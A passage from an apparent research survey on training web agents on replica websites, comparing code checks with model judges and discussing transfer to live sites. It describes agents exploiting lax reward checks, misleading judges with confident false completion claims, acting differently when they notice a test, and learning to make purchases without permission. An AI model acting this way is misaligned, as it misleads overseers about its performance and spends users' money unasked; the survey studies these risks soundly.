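The simplest repair is to compare answers according to their type. WebArena Verified (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), a task-by-task revision of WebArena, does this. Dong and colleagues describe its method as exact matching that accounts for the type of answer and ignores differences that don't affect the meaning. For example, such a check could treat "$320" and "320.00" as the same price but still reject a list of every fare on the page. A loose text search reduces false failures but accepts more false successes, while comparing by type can reduce both. Somebody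 still has to review the tasks, because comparing by type can't correct a stored answer that is wrong.

Andreux and colleagues replaced WebArena's text matching with a vote among five GPT-4.1 judges but kept its checks on URLs and page contents. WebArena has 176 tasks that only require the right text to appear in the answer, and 45 that require an exact match. The judges could be stricter than text matching on the first group and more lenient on the second.

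Their agent reached 69.6% with the new scoring and the 71 corrected tasks, and 67.4% with the new scoring alone, so the corrections made a net difference of about 18 tasks out of 812. The researchers don't give a score under the original text matching, so the effect of the judges is unknown. They were also scoring their own company's agent, and a team in that position is more likely to notice errors that lower its score than errors that raise it. However, the one published example of a changed count, from 24 orders to 21, looks like a plain correction.

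Voting reduces random errors but not shared ones. If each of five judges were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But five copies of one model judging the same answer are likely to make the same mistake. If they always did, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time.

Models do seem good at the narrow job of comparing an answer with a known correct one. Miyai and colleagues used GPT-4o for this in 24 of their 532 tasks, checked its verdicts on three agents by hand, and agreed with 70 of the 72. Both disagreements arose because the agent used a product's common short name instead of its official one. These tasks had clear instructions and carefully checked answers, which probably made the comparison easier than it was in WebArena.

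Running simple agents is another easy way to test the checks. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the score of an agent that does nothing. A trainer could run such an agent on every generated task, along with one that copies the whole page into its answer, and reject any check that either agent passes. This would have caught the checks that accepted empty replies in WebArena and unchanged databases in τ-bench. It would not catch a check that accepts a booking on the wrong date, because neither agent makes a booking.

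### Rules, judges and what their errors do to training

Programmatic checks tend to miss real successes, while model judges more often accept failures. Gan and colleagues found such misses in their own audit and cite AgentRewardBench, in which Lù and colleagues compared scorers with human labels on web episodes, as further evidence. The model judges that Rosset and colleagues tested on live sites accepted 8% to 60% of failures, compared with the rough estimate of 2% to 8% for WebArena's checks.

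This gives well-written checks an advantage for training, because reward precision usually depends more on rejecting failures than on accepting every success. The advantage is not guaranteed, since the best of those judges accepted 8% of failures, which matches the worse end of the estimate for WebArena, and a check that passes an agent for doing nothing is worse than either. The comparison is also uneven, because the judges had to infer what happened on live sites, while WebArena's checks could use stored answers and the replica's own pages.

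The false failures found in these audits are rarely random, which affects what an agent learns. Suppose four of eight attempts find the right fare, but the check accepts only the two that write it as "320.00". In reinforcement learning, the two attempts that answered "$320" receive the same penalty as the four that found the wrong fare. The agent learns the format the check accepts, which is harmless if the instruction asked for it, but some of the training also discourages the searching that found the right fare.

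False successes do more lasting damage when they follow a pattern. If a judge accepts one wrong-date booking in ten, more or less at random, the other nine receive no reward, so training still discourages the mistake. A check that never reads the date rewards all ten. Rejection fine-tuning then trains on all ten, and reinforcement learning gives a wrong-date booking the same reward as a correct one. The agent has no incentive to get the date right, and may stop checking it if that saves steps.

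Agents also learn to exploit lax checks during training, so an error rate measured beforehand can be too low by the end. Periodically auditing a new sample of rewarded episodes would show whether this is happening. A trainer who has saved the final states can then correct the check and rescore earlier episodes.

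## What training on replicas has achieved

Researchers have published scores from before and after training agents on five of the systems described so far. The reported scores rose in all five cases, mostly by more on tests that resemble the training sites. The main gains on live sites range from about 3 to 22 percentage points, and a model judge scored all of them.

| Study | Model | Training | Sites | Test | Before | After | Scorer |
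|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues (VeriEnv) | Qwen3-4B | Rejection fine-tuning | 97 | WebArena-Lite | 7.88% | 13.94% | Mostly code |
| | | | | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 13.18% | 20.45% | Model judge |
| | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Rejection fine-tuning | 97 | WebArena-Lite | 3.03% | 12.73% | Mostly code |
| | | | | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 11.36% | 24.55% | Model judge |
| Pandya and colleagues (Echoverse) | Qwen3.5-9B | Imitation of GPT-5.4 | 12 | Its own 14 test sets | 36.5% | 67.1% | Database, with a model comparing |
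| | | | | WebVoyager (live) | 66.5% | 71.5% | Model judge |
| | | | | Online-Mind2Web (live) | 40.5% | 43.4% | Model judge |
| Wu and colleagues (AutoWebWorld) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reinforcement learning on recorded steps | 29 | WebVoyager, 9 live sites | 5.62% | 27.42% | Model judge |
| Zhang and colleagues (trustworthy worlds) | Under 10 million parameters | Reinforcement learning | 350 | 180 WebArena tasks | 12.4% | 18.6% | Mostly code |
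| Wang and colleagues (CUA-GYM) | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Over 80 | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 54.5% | 62.1% | Code |
| | | | | WebArena | 40.8% | 44.5% | Mostly code |
| | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Over 80 | OSWorld-Verified (desktop) | 62.2% | 72.6% | Code |
| | | | | WebArena | 54.0% | 56.0% | Mostly code |

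"Before" is the starting model's score, except in the row for Zhang and colleagues, where it is the score of the same small agent trained on unrepaired sites. *OpenComputer* has no row because Wei and colleagues tested existing agents on it but did not train any.

### Learning from 97 copied sites

On WebArena-Lite's 165 tasks, Qwen went from 13 successes to 23, and LLaMA from 5 to 21. Qwen's gain is small enough that, if its two scores were independent samples, the 95% interval would run from just below zero to about 13 percentage points. LLaMA's gain is less likely to be due to chance. It improved on all five WebArena sites, though on the shopping site it went only from 0 to 2 of 46 tasks.

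The paper's text gives LLaMA's gain as 9.09 points, but its table gives 9.70, which matches the difference between the two scores. The table also lists 9.09 as the score of a rival method, so the figure in the text may be a copying error.

The Agent Data Protocol (ADP) merges existing collections of agent training data into one format. On live sites, LLaMA scored 24.09% when trained on ADP and 24.55% when trained with VeriEnv, a difference of one task out of 220. Chae and colleagues attribute ADP's result to its inclusion of data from Mind2Web, the collection the live benchmark builds on. This explanation is reasonable, but VeriEnv has a milder version of the same advantage, because its list of sites and its screenshots also come from Mind2Web.

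VeriEnv looks better when both models are considered. ADP lowered Qwen's scores, from 7.88% to 6.06% on WebArena-Lite and from 13.18% to 11.36% on live sites. Chae and colleagues found that the mixture of data formats made it harder for Qwen to reason coherently and write valid actions. But Qwen's gain from VeriEnv on live sites came mostly from medium-difficulty tasks, where its score rose from 9.41% to 23.53%. Its score on hard tasks fell from 11.63% to 6.98%.

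### VeriEnv against live-site training

Chae and colleagues also tested whether an agent can master a particular site by practising on a copy of it. They had the coding agent copy WebArena's sites, which stood in for real services, and trained the web agent only on the copies. They compared the results with those of PAE, the live-site method described in the first section.

On three kinds of site, the agent trained with VeriEnv kept improving from round to round, with larger and steadier gains than PAE's. The agent gained most on the shop and the shop's back office. Chae and colleagues plot these results as curves but give no table of scores. They conclude that executable checks give a more reliable learning signal.

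The curves support VeriEnv as a whole, but they can't show how much the checks contributed, because the two methods differ in three ways:

- **Sites:** PAE is designed for real websites, while VeriEnv uses generated copies.
- **Tasks:** PAE's task writer can't see a site's data. VeriEnv's task writer queries the database and looks for questions with one definite answer.
- **Reward:** PAE uses a model's verdict, while VeriEnv compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

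Clearer tasks alone could explain VeriEnv's lead. When a task is as vague as PAE's recipe request, an agent can miss the intended recipe and the judge may still accept the attempt because its information seems relevant. Chae and colleagues attribute such false successes to both the ambiguous task and the judge. If the task had named the recipe and asked for its rating, the same judge might well have noticed the mistake.

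### Changing only the reward

A fair test of the programmatic check would change only how episodes are scored. A researcher could save one batch of episodes from one replica, score each episode with both the check and a judge, and train one copy of the model on each set of accepted episodes. The two sets should be the same size, because a lenient judge accepts more episodes and would otherwise provide more training data. VeriEnv already has the sites, tasks and checks for this, and its training runs needed only two GPUs.

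A literature search found no experiment of this kind on a web replica. The closest match is the comparison of reinforcement learning runs described in the first section, which used phone apps. In that comparison, rule-based rewards produced a better agent than any of the judges did.

In *OpenComputer*, Wei and colleagues had people label the results of 120 desktop tasks, then scored the same episodes with their programmatic checks and with a model judge. The checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge tended to miss small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. The checks would probably make a better reward, but nobody trained an agent on either set of verdicts.

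Zhang and colleagues compared two rewards, both computed by code, and changed nothing else. The first rewarded the agent only for finishing the task. The second also rewarded progress, such as filling in a form correctly or creating the right record. On generated sites kept out of training, the agent completed 42.6% of tasks with the first reward and 58.7% with the second. They also had a language model score progress in some episodes, but did not train an agent on those scores. The model overestimated progress when the page looked right but the stored data was wrong.

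The same study tested its agents on three outside benchmarks, including WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and MiniWoB++, a set of short exercises on very simple pages.

| Training | WebArena, 180 tasks | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
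| Repaired sites, reward for progress as well | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Each figure is an average over three runs, with an uncertainty of two to three points either way. Repairing the sites clearly helped on the two simpler benchmarks. On WebArena, the 2.3-point gain from repair alone is within the uncertainty, and only the full method is clearly ahead of training on unrepaired sites. All three benchmarks are self-hosted, so these results show transfer from one set of artificial sites to another.

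Studies outside web replicas suggest what a reward-only experiment might find. *ZeroGUI* (2025) trained agents to use graphical interfaces, with a model judge deciding the reward, and found that false successes did more harm than false failures. Its system therefore asks the judge several times and can require a unanimous verdict before it gives a reward. *VerIF* (2025) trained a language model to follow written instructions under different rewards. The reward rose faster when it came only from a model judge, possibly because the judge was easier to exploit. The model trained with only code checks did significantly worse, but those checks tested just part of each instruction. A web check that covers only some of a task's requirements could have the same problem.

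### Learning from a stronger model

Echoverse produced the largest gain in the table on its own tests, but its agent learned by imitating another model. Pandya and colleagues had GPT-5.4 attempt the training tasks, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the 21,009 episodes that passed the checks. The trained model's average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4.

The student beat its teacher on some of the 14 test sets, including the email application (81.1% against 74.5%) and the banking application (94.6% against 92.8%). This can happen because the student trains only on episodes in which the teacher succeeded. Both scored lower on the lodging site, where the student reached 37.6% and the teacher 50.4%.

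The result shows that a small model can learn to operate these applications well. It is weaker evidence for the value of an accurate check, because most of the teacher's episodes were probably successful before filtering. When an agent succeeds 80% of the time, even a scorer that accepts 10% of failures has a reward precision of 97% (see the table in the first section). A check matters much more in VeriEnv's setting, where a weak model learns from its own rare successes. Training a second student on GPT-5.4's unfiltered episodes would show how much the Echoverse checks added.

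Most of the Echoverse test sets use the same applications as the training tasks. On live sites, with a browser service that gets around blocks, the model gained 5.0 points on WebVoyager and 2.9 on Online-Mind2Web. Without the service, it gained 4.7 and 7.7 points. Pandya and colleagues expected modest gains, since these benchmarks mostly involve finding information on public sites, while their environments train agents to change things in private accounts.

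If that explanation is right, an environment that resembles a live site should help more on that site. Pandya and colleagues report that adding their code-hosting application to an earlier, smaller training mix raised the model's score on live GitHub tasks from 58.5% (24 of 41) to 63.4% (26 of 41). The evidence for the explanation is therefore a difference of two tasks.

In CUA-GYM, Wang and colleagues also began with imitation, training on 3,578 successful episodes from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then used reinforcement learning on 10,858 tasks, with rewards from generated checks. The smaller model's desktop score was 54.5% at the start, about 53% after imitation and 62.1% after reinforcement learning. The gain therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, which makes it better evidence that the checks are useful for training than the Echoverse result.

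The gains on WebArena were smaller: 3.7 points for the 35-billion-parameter model and 2.0 for the larger one. None of WebArena's sites was among the 94 imitation web applications in CUA-GYM, so these gains are transfer to unfamiliar sites. But two points is only about 16 of 812 tasks, and Wang and colleagues ran their largest experiments only once. WebArena's checks also reject some correct answers because of their format, so an agent could gain a few points just by phrasing its answers differently.

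Reinforcement learning also made the smaller CUA-GYM agent faster. The agent learned to send several actions at once, such as opening a menu and choosing two items in a row, which shortened its episodes by 33% to 45% with no loss of performance. Wang and colleagues did not reward speed directly. They attribute the change to the step limit, because an agent that ran out of steps received less reward than one that finished.

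### Learning the interface

The AutoWebWorld agent made the largest gain on live sites, from 5.62% to 27.42%. Wu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on about 16,000 recorded steps, using only recordings that succeeded on the generated sites. They rewarded individual actions, such as clicking in the right place, rather than success on a finished task, since the agent did not attempt whole tasks during training.

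Much of this gain may have come from learning how to operate the test browser, rather than from learning about websites. Wu and colleagues trained the model on different amounts of data:

| Training examples | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.92% | 1.22% |
| 256 | 17.59% | 7.32% |
| 1,024 | 19.09% | 7.93% |
| 16,253 | 27.42% | 14.02% |

After 256 examples, the agent had made more than half of its total gain on WebVoyager. Those examples contain about as many steps as 20 recorded episodes. That is very little experience of the web, but it could be enough to teach the agent to format its actions correctly and finish within the 15-action limit. The later rise from 19.09% to 27.42% is better evidence that the agent learned something about using websites.

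The low scores of stronger models also suggest a problem with the set-up. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the code for the AutoWebWorld sites, scored 5.46% in this test, and GPT-5.1 scored 18.96%. The trained agent's lead over them is therefore probably weak evidence that it is more capable.

Two other benchmarks, ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, measure only whether a model can find the right element on a screen, and they don't need a model judge. The AutoWebWorld agent improved from 84.83% to 86.16% on ScreenSpot-V2 and from 23.2% to 27.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Both gains are much smaller than the one on WebVoyager.

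In Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their model just enough examples to learn the required action format before they measured its starting score. Chae and colleagues did not describe such a step for VeriEnv, and they credit its gains partly to the model learning a more stable pattern of reasoning and actions. The VeriEnv and AutoWebWorld gains would be easier to interpret if the starting models had already known the format.

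### More sites or more episodes

A trainer with a fixed budget can generate more sites or collect more episodes on existing ones. The experimental results seem to conflict on which helps more.

VeriEnv's scores on WebArena and Online-Mind2Web generally rose as Chae and colleagues added training sites. But each site came with about 50 tasks, so adding sites probably added episodes too, which may also have raised the scores. For AutoWebWorld, Wu and colleagues varied the number of examples but did not test the number of sites separately.

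In Echoverse, Pandya and colleagues conclude that a greater variety of environments helps transfer to live sites more than a greater number of episodes. When they went from 6,400 to about 20,000 episodes on the same environments, the score on their own tests kept rising, but on live sites WebVoyager rose only from 54.8% to 55.6% and Online-Mind2Web fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding environments raised both the average on their own tests and the WebVoyager score, though the added environments may also have brought extra episodes.

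Wang and colleagues separated the two more carefully, using imitation of Claude's successful episodes and testing the result on desktop tasks:

| Environments | Episodes per environment | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Moving from 10 environments to 80 with the same total number of episodes gave a modest improvement. Doubling the episodes on the 80 environments gave a substantially larger one. Wang and colleagues say that adding episodes alone can't match the gains from adding environments, but they did not report the run needed to support that claim, which would use 10 environments and 6,000 episodes.

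The two results may be consistent, because the studies had different amounts of data per environment. Echoverse had over 500 episodes per environment on average before live scores flattened, while CUA-GYM's 80 environments had only 38 each before the doubling. An agent with 38 examples from an application probably has much left to learn from it. After several hundred, more examples may mainly teach it the details of that application. This would favour collecting more episodes at first and adding sites once the gains on unfamiliar sites level off. It is unclear when that happens, since one study measured transfer to live websites and the other to desktop programs.

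### What a judge's errors do to a live gain

On live sites, the researchers had no database to check, so they used models to score their trained agents. Chae and colleagues used WebJudge-7B, a small model built for Online-Mind2Web, Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, and Pandya and colleagues used each benchmark's standard judge. The evidence that training with programmatic checks helps agents on live sites therefore depends on model judges, which those checks were meant to replace.

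A judge's errors don't necessarily exaggerate a gain. In the notation of the first section, where p is the true success rate and t and f are the shares of successes and failures that the judge accepts:

reported score = pt + (1 − p)f

If t and f stay the same after training, this gives:

reported gain = (t − f) × true gain

If a judge's error rates stay constant, an improvement looks smaller than it is. For example, with a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.

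Training can change f, the share of an agent's failures that the judge accepts. Suppose the agent's true success rate stays at 5%, and the judge accepts 90% of its successes both before and after training. Before training, the agent often stops without an answer, and the judge accepts 8% of its failures. After training, it always gives a specific, confident answer, and the judge accepts 16%. The reported success rate rises from 12.1% to 19.7%, although the agent is no better at the tasks. This 7.6-point rise is about the size of the gain Chae and colleagues report for Qwen on live sites.

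Training on replicas could plausibly make an agent's failures more convincing. VeriEnv's checks look for particular text in the final answer, so the agent learns from episodes that end with a definite statement. Pandya and colleagues say live-site judges typically err by accepting an agent's confident claim that it completed an action. They consider such errors tolerable in a benchmark but not in a training reward. Tolerating them in a benchmark is fair when they affect all agents equally, but they may not if training makes some agents' failures more convincing.

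The gains on live sites are probably at least partly real, because agents also improved on tests scored mostly by code. Both VeriEnv models improved on WebArena-Lite, and CUA-GYM's agents improved on WebArena. But those tests use replicas, so they can't confirm the size of a gain on live sites.

The choice of live sites adds to the uncertainty, because the scores cover only sites that let agents in. Chae and colleagues dropped 80 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because the sites blocked agents, and Wu and colleagues kept only the nine most stable WebVoyager sites.

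People could check the gains on live websites by reading a sample of episodes from before and after training, without knowing which agent produced each one. PAE used annotators to check its results in a similar way.

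## What realism is lost, and how it can be measured

The Echoverse agent gained about 31 points on its own tests but only 3 to 8 points on live sites. Differences between the tasks explain some of this gap. The rest may come from the replicas, which leave out much of what an agent encounters on the real web.

Omissions from a cloned site matter when they change what an agent learns. For example, if the checkout accepts every card, the agent never has to deal with a rejected payment. A button in the wrong shade of blue won't affect what it learns.

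### What replicas leave out

The most damaging omissions are probably in how a site behaves. Real sites reject some requests and display the reason in a line of text that the agent has to notice. If a replica accepts every form, the agent can earn its reward by pressing submit and reporting success, so it has no reason to look at the page afterwards. Steps on a real site also depend on each other. A delivery address determines the shipping options, and a room may no longer be available if a guest changes the booking dates. An agent that never encounters such dependencies doesn't learn to go back and revise an earlier choice.

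A cloned site can look convincing but work poorly. Students who tested VeriEnv's copied sites rated their appearance 4.7 out of 5, although search worked only 81% of the time. *WebHarbor* (2026), which presents 153 replicas built by coding agents with help from 57 volunteers, reports similar problems. In a pilot of 26 sites, 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that didn't respond, and 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions. Human reviewers easily found these faults, which the coding agents had often missed. An agent that trains with a broken search box may learn to page through whole lists instead, which is impractical in a shop with a million products.

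If a replica shop has so little data that it sells only one kettle, the first search result is always right, and the agent learns to buy it without reading the details. A live shop may return hundreds of kettles with an advertisement at the top. *WebHarbor* therefore adds near misses, items that resemble the right one but fail some part of the request. It also compares its copy of Amazon with earlier ones, including the copy in CUA-GYM, which has generic pictures of scenery where the product photos should be. *WebHarbor* competes with these collections, so its comparison may be biased, but an agent that never needs the pictures will probably learn to rely on the text and struggle when a user asks for the shirt with the narrower stripes.

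Most replicas also have only one design for each control. Pandya and colleagues point out that live sites display date pickers and search filters in many different ways. An agent that practises on only one calendar can learn that the arrow in the top right corner shows the next month, and then fail on a site where the months scroll.

Replicas usually freeze time. The date in Echoverse never changes, so a task means the same thing on every attempt and the results can be compared. Pandya and colleagues describe this as trading "a little surface realism" for control. However, the agent may memorise the date of "next Friday", and it never learns that a price on the results page can change before checkout. Real sites also change their layout over time, and an agent trained on one version gets no practice in handling those changes.

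Replicas also lack the other people who, on a real service, answer messages, outbid the user or take the last room. A good replica delivers a message to the recipient's inbox, but nobody replies unless the builder simulates a reply. An agent can then learn to treat a meeting as arranged once it has sent the invitation, whereas a human assistant would wait to see whether the other person accepts.

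When placeholder files replace videos and documents, an agent can practise finding and downloading a document but not reading it. If the reward depends only on reaching the file, the agent may learn to stop once it gets there.

Replicas tend to leave out the interruptions and delays of real sites. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an automated system for building test sites, argues that controlled sites make agents look more robust than they are because the sites lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays. An agent trained without these may keep clicking on a button behind a cookie dialog, or press "Buy" twice when a page is slow. Many trainers would not want an agent to learn to defeat bot checks. It would be more useful for the agent to learn to tell the user that the site has blocked the task, but it can't practise that on a site that never blocks it.

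Repairing a replica can make this last problem worse by removing faults like those the agent will meet on the live web. When a button there doesn't work, the agent has to notice that nothing happened and try something else. Pandya and colleagues consider recovery the area where learning by imitation is weakest, because recordings of flawless work contain no mistakes to recover from. A trainer could deliberately make a few controls fail while leaving another route open. Unlike an accidental fault that makes the task impossible, this would let the agent earn a reward for recovering.

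### Deep and shallow sites

Pandya and colleagues use the term depth for how well a site supports the work that agents practise on it. By their definition, a site is deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require, from start to finish through the pages, and if each workflow leaves an effect in the stored data that is precise enough to check. This has five parts:

- Controls, permissions and errors follow the logic of the real product.
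- Data stays consistent across users and screens. Cancelling a meeting, for example, clears it from both people's calendars.
- An early choice limits what can happen later.
- The stored data determines success, whatever the screen shows.
- The workflow is worth learning.

Depth is therefore relative to the tasks. A replica of a bank can be deep without a mortgage calculator if no task needs one. A booking site that can't change the number of guests is shallow however many pages it has. Taken literally, this definition would let a builder make a shallow site deep by deleting the tasks it can't support. Pandya and colleagues reduce that risk by choosing the workflows before they build the site. The definition also leaves out much of the realism described above, since a deep site can still have one calendar design, a fixed date and no pop-ups.

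To test whether depth matters, they chose two live sites from the WebVoyager benchmark, the recipe site Allrecipes and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They trained one version of their 9-billion-parameter model on episodes from shallow environments for these two subjects and another on episodes from deep ones. Tasks in the shallow environments were short and self-contained, while those in the deep ones had several dependent steps, so an early action changed what the agent could do later. Both versions then attempted WebVoyager tasks on the live sites.

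| Training | Allrecipes (live) | Hugging Face (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.0% | 48.0% |
| Shallow environments | 75.0% | 48.0% |
| Deep environments | 85.0% | 65.0% |

Pandya and colleagues attribute the result to the habits each environment allowed. Easy sites never penalised an agent for needless steps, loops or repeated actions that had no effect. The agent trained on deep environments looped less and ran out of steps on 9 of 37 Hugging Face tasks, down from 15.

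They treat this result as evidence that training in a shallow environment can be worse than no training, but not as an estimate of how much depth helps. The test had two subjects with a few dozen tasks each, and the two sets of training episodes were similar in size but not matched episode by episode.

Even the more modest conclusion is uncertain. On a 40-task test, the drop from 80% to 75% would be two tasks. The gain on Hugging Face is larger, about six of 37 tasks, but if the two scores were independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would still run from about −5 to +39 points.

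The experiment changed both the environments and the tasks. An agent that practises only short tasks may do badly on longer ones even if its training site works perfectly. A cleaner comparison would use the same deep site for short and long tasks. If the long tasks alone produced the gain, trainers could get much of the benefit by writing better tasks for the sites they already have, which costs less than building deeper ones.

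Repairs to Echoverse's lodging site give some further support for depth. A model trained on the site's first version scored 16.2%, and one trained on the repaired version scored 38.5%. But the tasks and checks changed along with the site, and each model was tested with the test for its own version, so part of the rise may reflect a fairer test.

### Practising one control in many forms

Sometimes an agent understands a whole booking but can't operate the calendar. Pandya and colleagues built an environment that consists of date pickers, because another booking site would add only one more calendar. The environment has 100 designs, covering six basic types of date picker and ten settings, such as scheduling and insurance. The hardest tasks require the agent to work out a date before selecting it, for example "10 business days after a start date". A second environment has 200 designs covering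 20 types of search filter.

For testing, they kept back ten types of date picker, including scroll wheels and calendars coloured like heat maps, and nine types of panel that combine several filters. They then trained versions of the model on one environment or both:

| Test | Starting model | Trained on date pickers | Trained on filters | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date pickers, familiar types | 60.0% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 83.5% |
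| Date pickers, new types | 34.0% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Filters, familiar types | 76.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Filters, new types | 62.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Pandya and colleagues conclude that the model learned a rule and not just a layout, because the gains extend to types it had never seen. It does seem to have learned more than memorised positions, but what it learned may have little to do with calendars. Practice with filters alone raised the score on new date pickers by 16.7 points, compared with 20 points for practice with date pickers. Much of the improvement must come from something the two exercises share, such as hitting small targets or checking that a selection has registered before submitting it.

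New calendars also remained difficult. The model trained on both environments got 57.3% of them right, while GPT-5.4 got 94.7%.

The same training, on two single-control environments that contain no complete application, raised the live score on Online-Mind2Web from 29.5% to 34.3%. Training on all twelve Echoverse environments raised it from the same starting score to 37.2%, without the browser service that gets around blocks. The two environments were therefore enough for 4.8 of the 7.7 points gained. If this holds up, varying the interface could be a low-effort way to improve transfer. However, 4.8 points is about 14 of the benchmark's 300 tasks, and a difference of that size between two independent samples could be chance.

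### Google's simulated web and the problem of fake sites

Google has tried to make the whole web look real to an agent. As Europa Press reported in *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026), the company built an isolated copy of the internet for training and testing its browsing agents. Google calls it a "mirror dimension", and it works like this:

1. The agent uses a version of the Chrome browser inside a sealed container that blocks all traffic to the public internet.
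2. When the agent tries to open a site such as YouTube, the system intercepts the request and sends it to a local server, which holds a simulated version of the site.
3. The system creates a security certificate for that address on the spot. The browser has instructions to trust the authority behind the certificate, so it treats the connection as genuine and shows no warning.

Three subagents build the sites. One decides what each site must do, such as keeping the contents of a shopping cart, and makes simple images. Another writes the code, and a third looks for programming errors, faulty layouts and accessibility problems. Its checks would catch a page that crashes, but might miss a filter that returns the wrong products.

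The system serves safety testing as well as training. Google can run thousands of tests a day to see how an agent behaves over long tasks and under attack, with no risk that it will delete somebody's data or buy something by accident. A convincing site is especially important for these tests. According to Europa Press, an agent that notices dead buttons on a static page may suspect a test, which sometimes leads it to act differently. The results can then be wrong in either direction, because the agent may behave better than usual if it recognises the test, or take more risks if nothing on the site seems real.

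Training on a replica risks tying an agent's habits to signs that the site is a replica. Suppose an agent is rewarded for completing purchases on sites where the money is imaginary and no user is available to confirm the order. It may learn to buy without asking. If that habit carries over to live sites, the agent will spend real money without permission. If it doesn't, because the agent treats live sites differently, useful habits may fail to carry over too.

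Google's interception removes one obvious sign that a site is a copy, because the browser shows the real address. Many other signs can remain, such as a small catalogue, an old date or the absence of advertisements. Builders who sell or publish replicas also have a legal reason to leave signs in place. The United replica's new name, "Fly Unified", makes it easier to recognise as a copy.

A trainer could test whether an agent can tell replicas from live sites by showing it screenshots of both in equal numbers and asking which are real. A score near 50% would mean that it can't. An agent that scores higher may still behave the same way on both, so a second test should measure behaviour. The trainer could run the same tasks twice on one replica, once at its usual address and once at an address containing the words "test site", and count how often the agent asks for permission before making a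 purchase. If the counts differ, results from replicas are a less reliable guide to how the agent will behave on the live web.

### How large the gap might be

Chae and colleagues argue that the difference between synthetic and real websites is much smaller than the one in robotics, where agents that learn in a simulator often fail in the physical world. A robotics simulator can only approximate friction or the weight of an object, while a website is already software, so a copy could in principle respond to every click exactly as the original does.

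Their claim holds only if the copy faithfully reproduces the site's functions and the way its data changes, and copies made from screenshots, as VeriEnv's are, may not do so. Chae and colleagues also encourage builders to limit the realism of sensitive workflows to prevent misuse, which would widen the gap between the copy and the real site for the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. They recommend further study of transfer to real sites, including safety tests before anyone uses the agents there.

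A more mixed view is that training transfers well from copies of services and less well from copies of large public sites. A team chat program or a bank's payment page has a limited number of functions, and its data belongs mostly to one user or company, so a builder can reproduce most of what matters. But Amazon and YouTube depend on huge catalogues and on systems that rank them. *WebHarbor* calls rebuilding such sites in full impractical and copies only what the chosen tasks need.

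The gains reported so far on live sites are inconclusive, because some rest on a few tasks and others may partly reflect learning the action format. The services that ought to transfer best are mostly behind logins, and the standard live benchmarks don't cover them. As a result, there are almost no live measurements for the kind of site where the case for replicas is strongest.

### Measuring the transfer gap

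The transfer gap is the part of a gain on replicas that does not appear on live sites. Subtracting Echoverse's live gain from the gain on its own tests doesn't measure it, because the two sets of tests contain different tasks. A proper measurement needs pairs, with each task set once on a replica and once on the live site it copies. The same agent attempts both versions before and after training, which gives four scores:

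transfer gap = (replica score after − replica score before) − (live score after − live score before)

Here is an invented example:

| Site | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Live | 25% | 40% | 15 points |

The transfer gap is 15 points, so half of the gain carried over. The gap excludes the 5-point difference before training, which only shows that the live tasks were somewhat harder.

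Human raters should score episodes from both the replica and the live site, without knowing which agent produced each one. If code scores the replica and a model judge scores the live site, their different errors can create a gap or hide one. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 40% on both. A code check that accepts 80% of successes and 2% of failures would give a measured rate of 33% on the replica, while a judge that accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures would give 48% on the live site. The 15-point gap would come entirely from scoring errors.

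The tasks should be new to the agent and possible on both sites. Because prices and stock change, somebody has to establish the right answer on the day of each live attempt. Running the untrained and trained agents within a few hours of each other also helps, so that they face roughly the same site. Tasks that change something require test accounts and actions that can be undone, such as saving an item or editing a profile. A purchase can go as far as the payment page. Irreversible actions remain unmeasured because they can't be tested safely without the site owner's cooperation.

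Scorers should also record why each live attempt failed. The live score falls when the site blocks the agent, when a page has changed, or when the agent makes a mistake, but a better replica would mainly reduce the agent's mistakes. Blocks are common enough to dominate the result. In *WebHarbor*'s experiments, bot detection stopped about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. A trainer could report one live score for all tasks and another for those the agent could attempt.

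Such a study needs more tasks than most of the live comparisons so far. For each pair, the change on the replica minus the change on the live site is a number from −2 to 2. If its standard deviation is about 0.7, which is plausible for scores like those in the example, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × 0.7 / √(number of pairs)

The margin of error is about 10 points with 200 pairs and about 5 with 800. Each pair produces four episodes, so 200 pairs would produce 800 episodes to score. At three minutes each, scoring them would take 40 hours, which is modest compared with what training requires.

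*WebHarbor* already supplies much of the material for comparing replicas with live sites. It includes replicas of all 15 WebVoyager sites, which were designed around the benchmark's 643 tasks and kept out of training. About 22% of the original tasks are outdated on the live web, so roughly 500 could be run on both the replica and the live site, enough for a margin of error of about 6 points. Training on the other replicas and testing on these paired tasks would measure how well general skills carry over. Training on the 15 replicas, with different tasks, would measure the benefit of practising on a copy of the site the agent will use.

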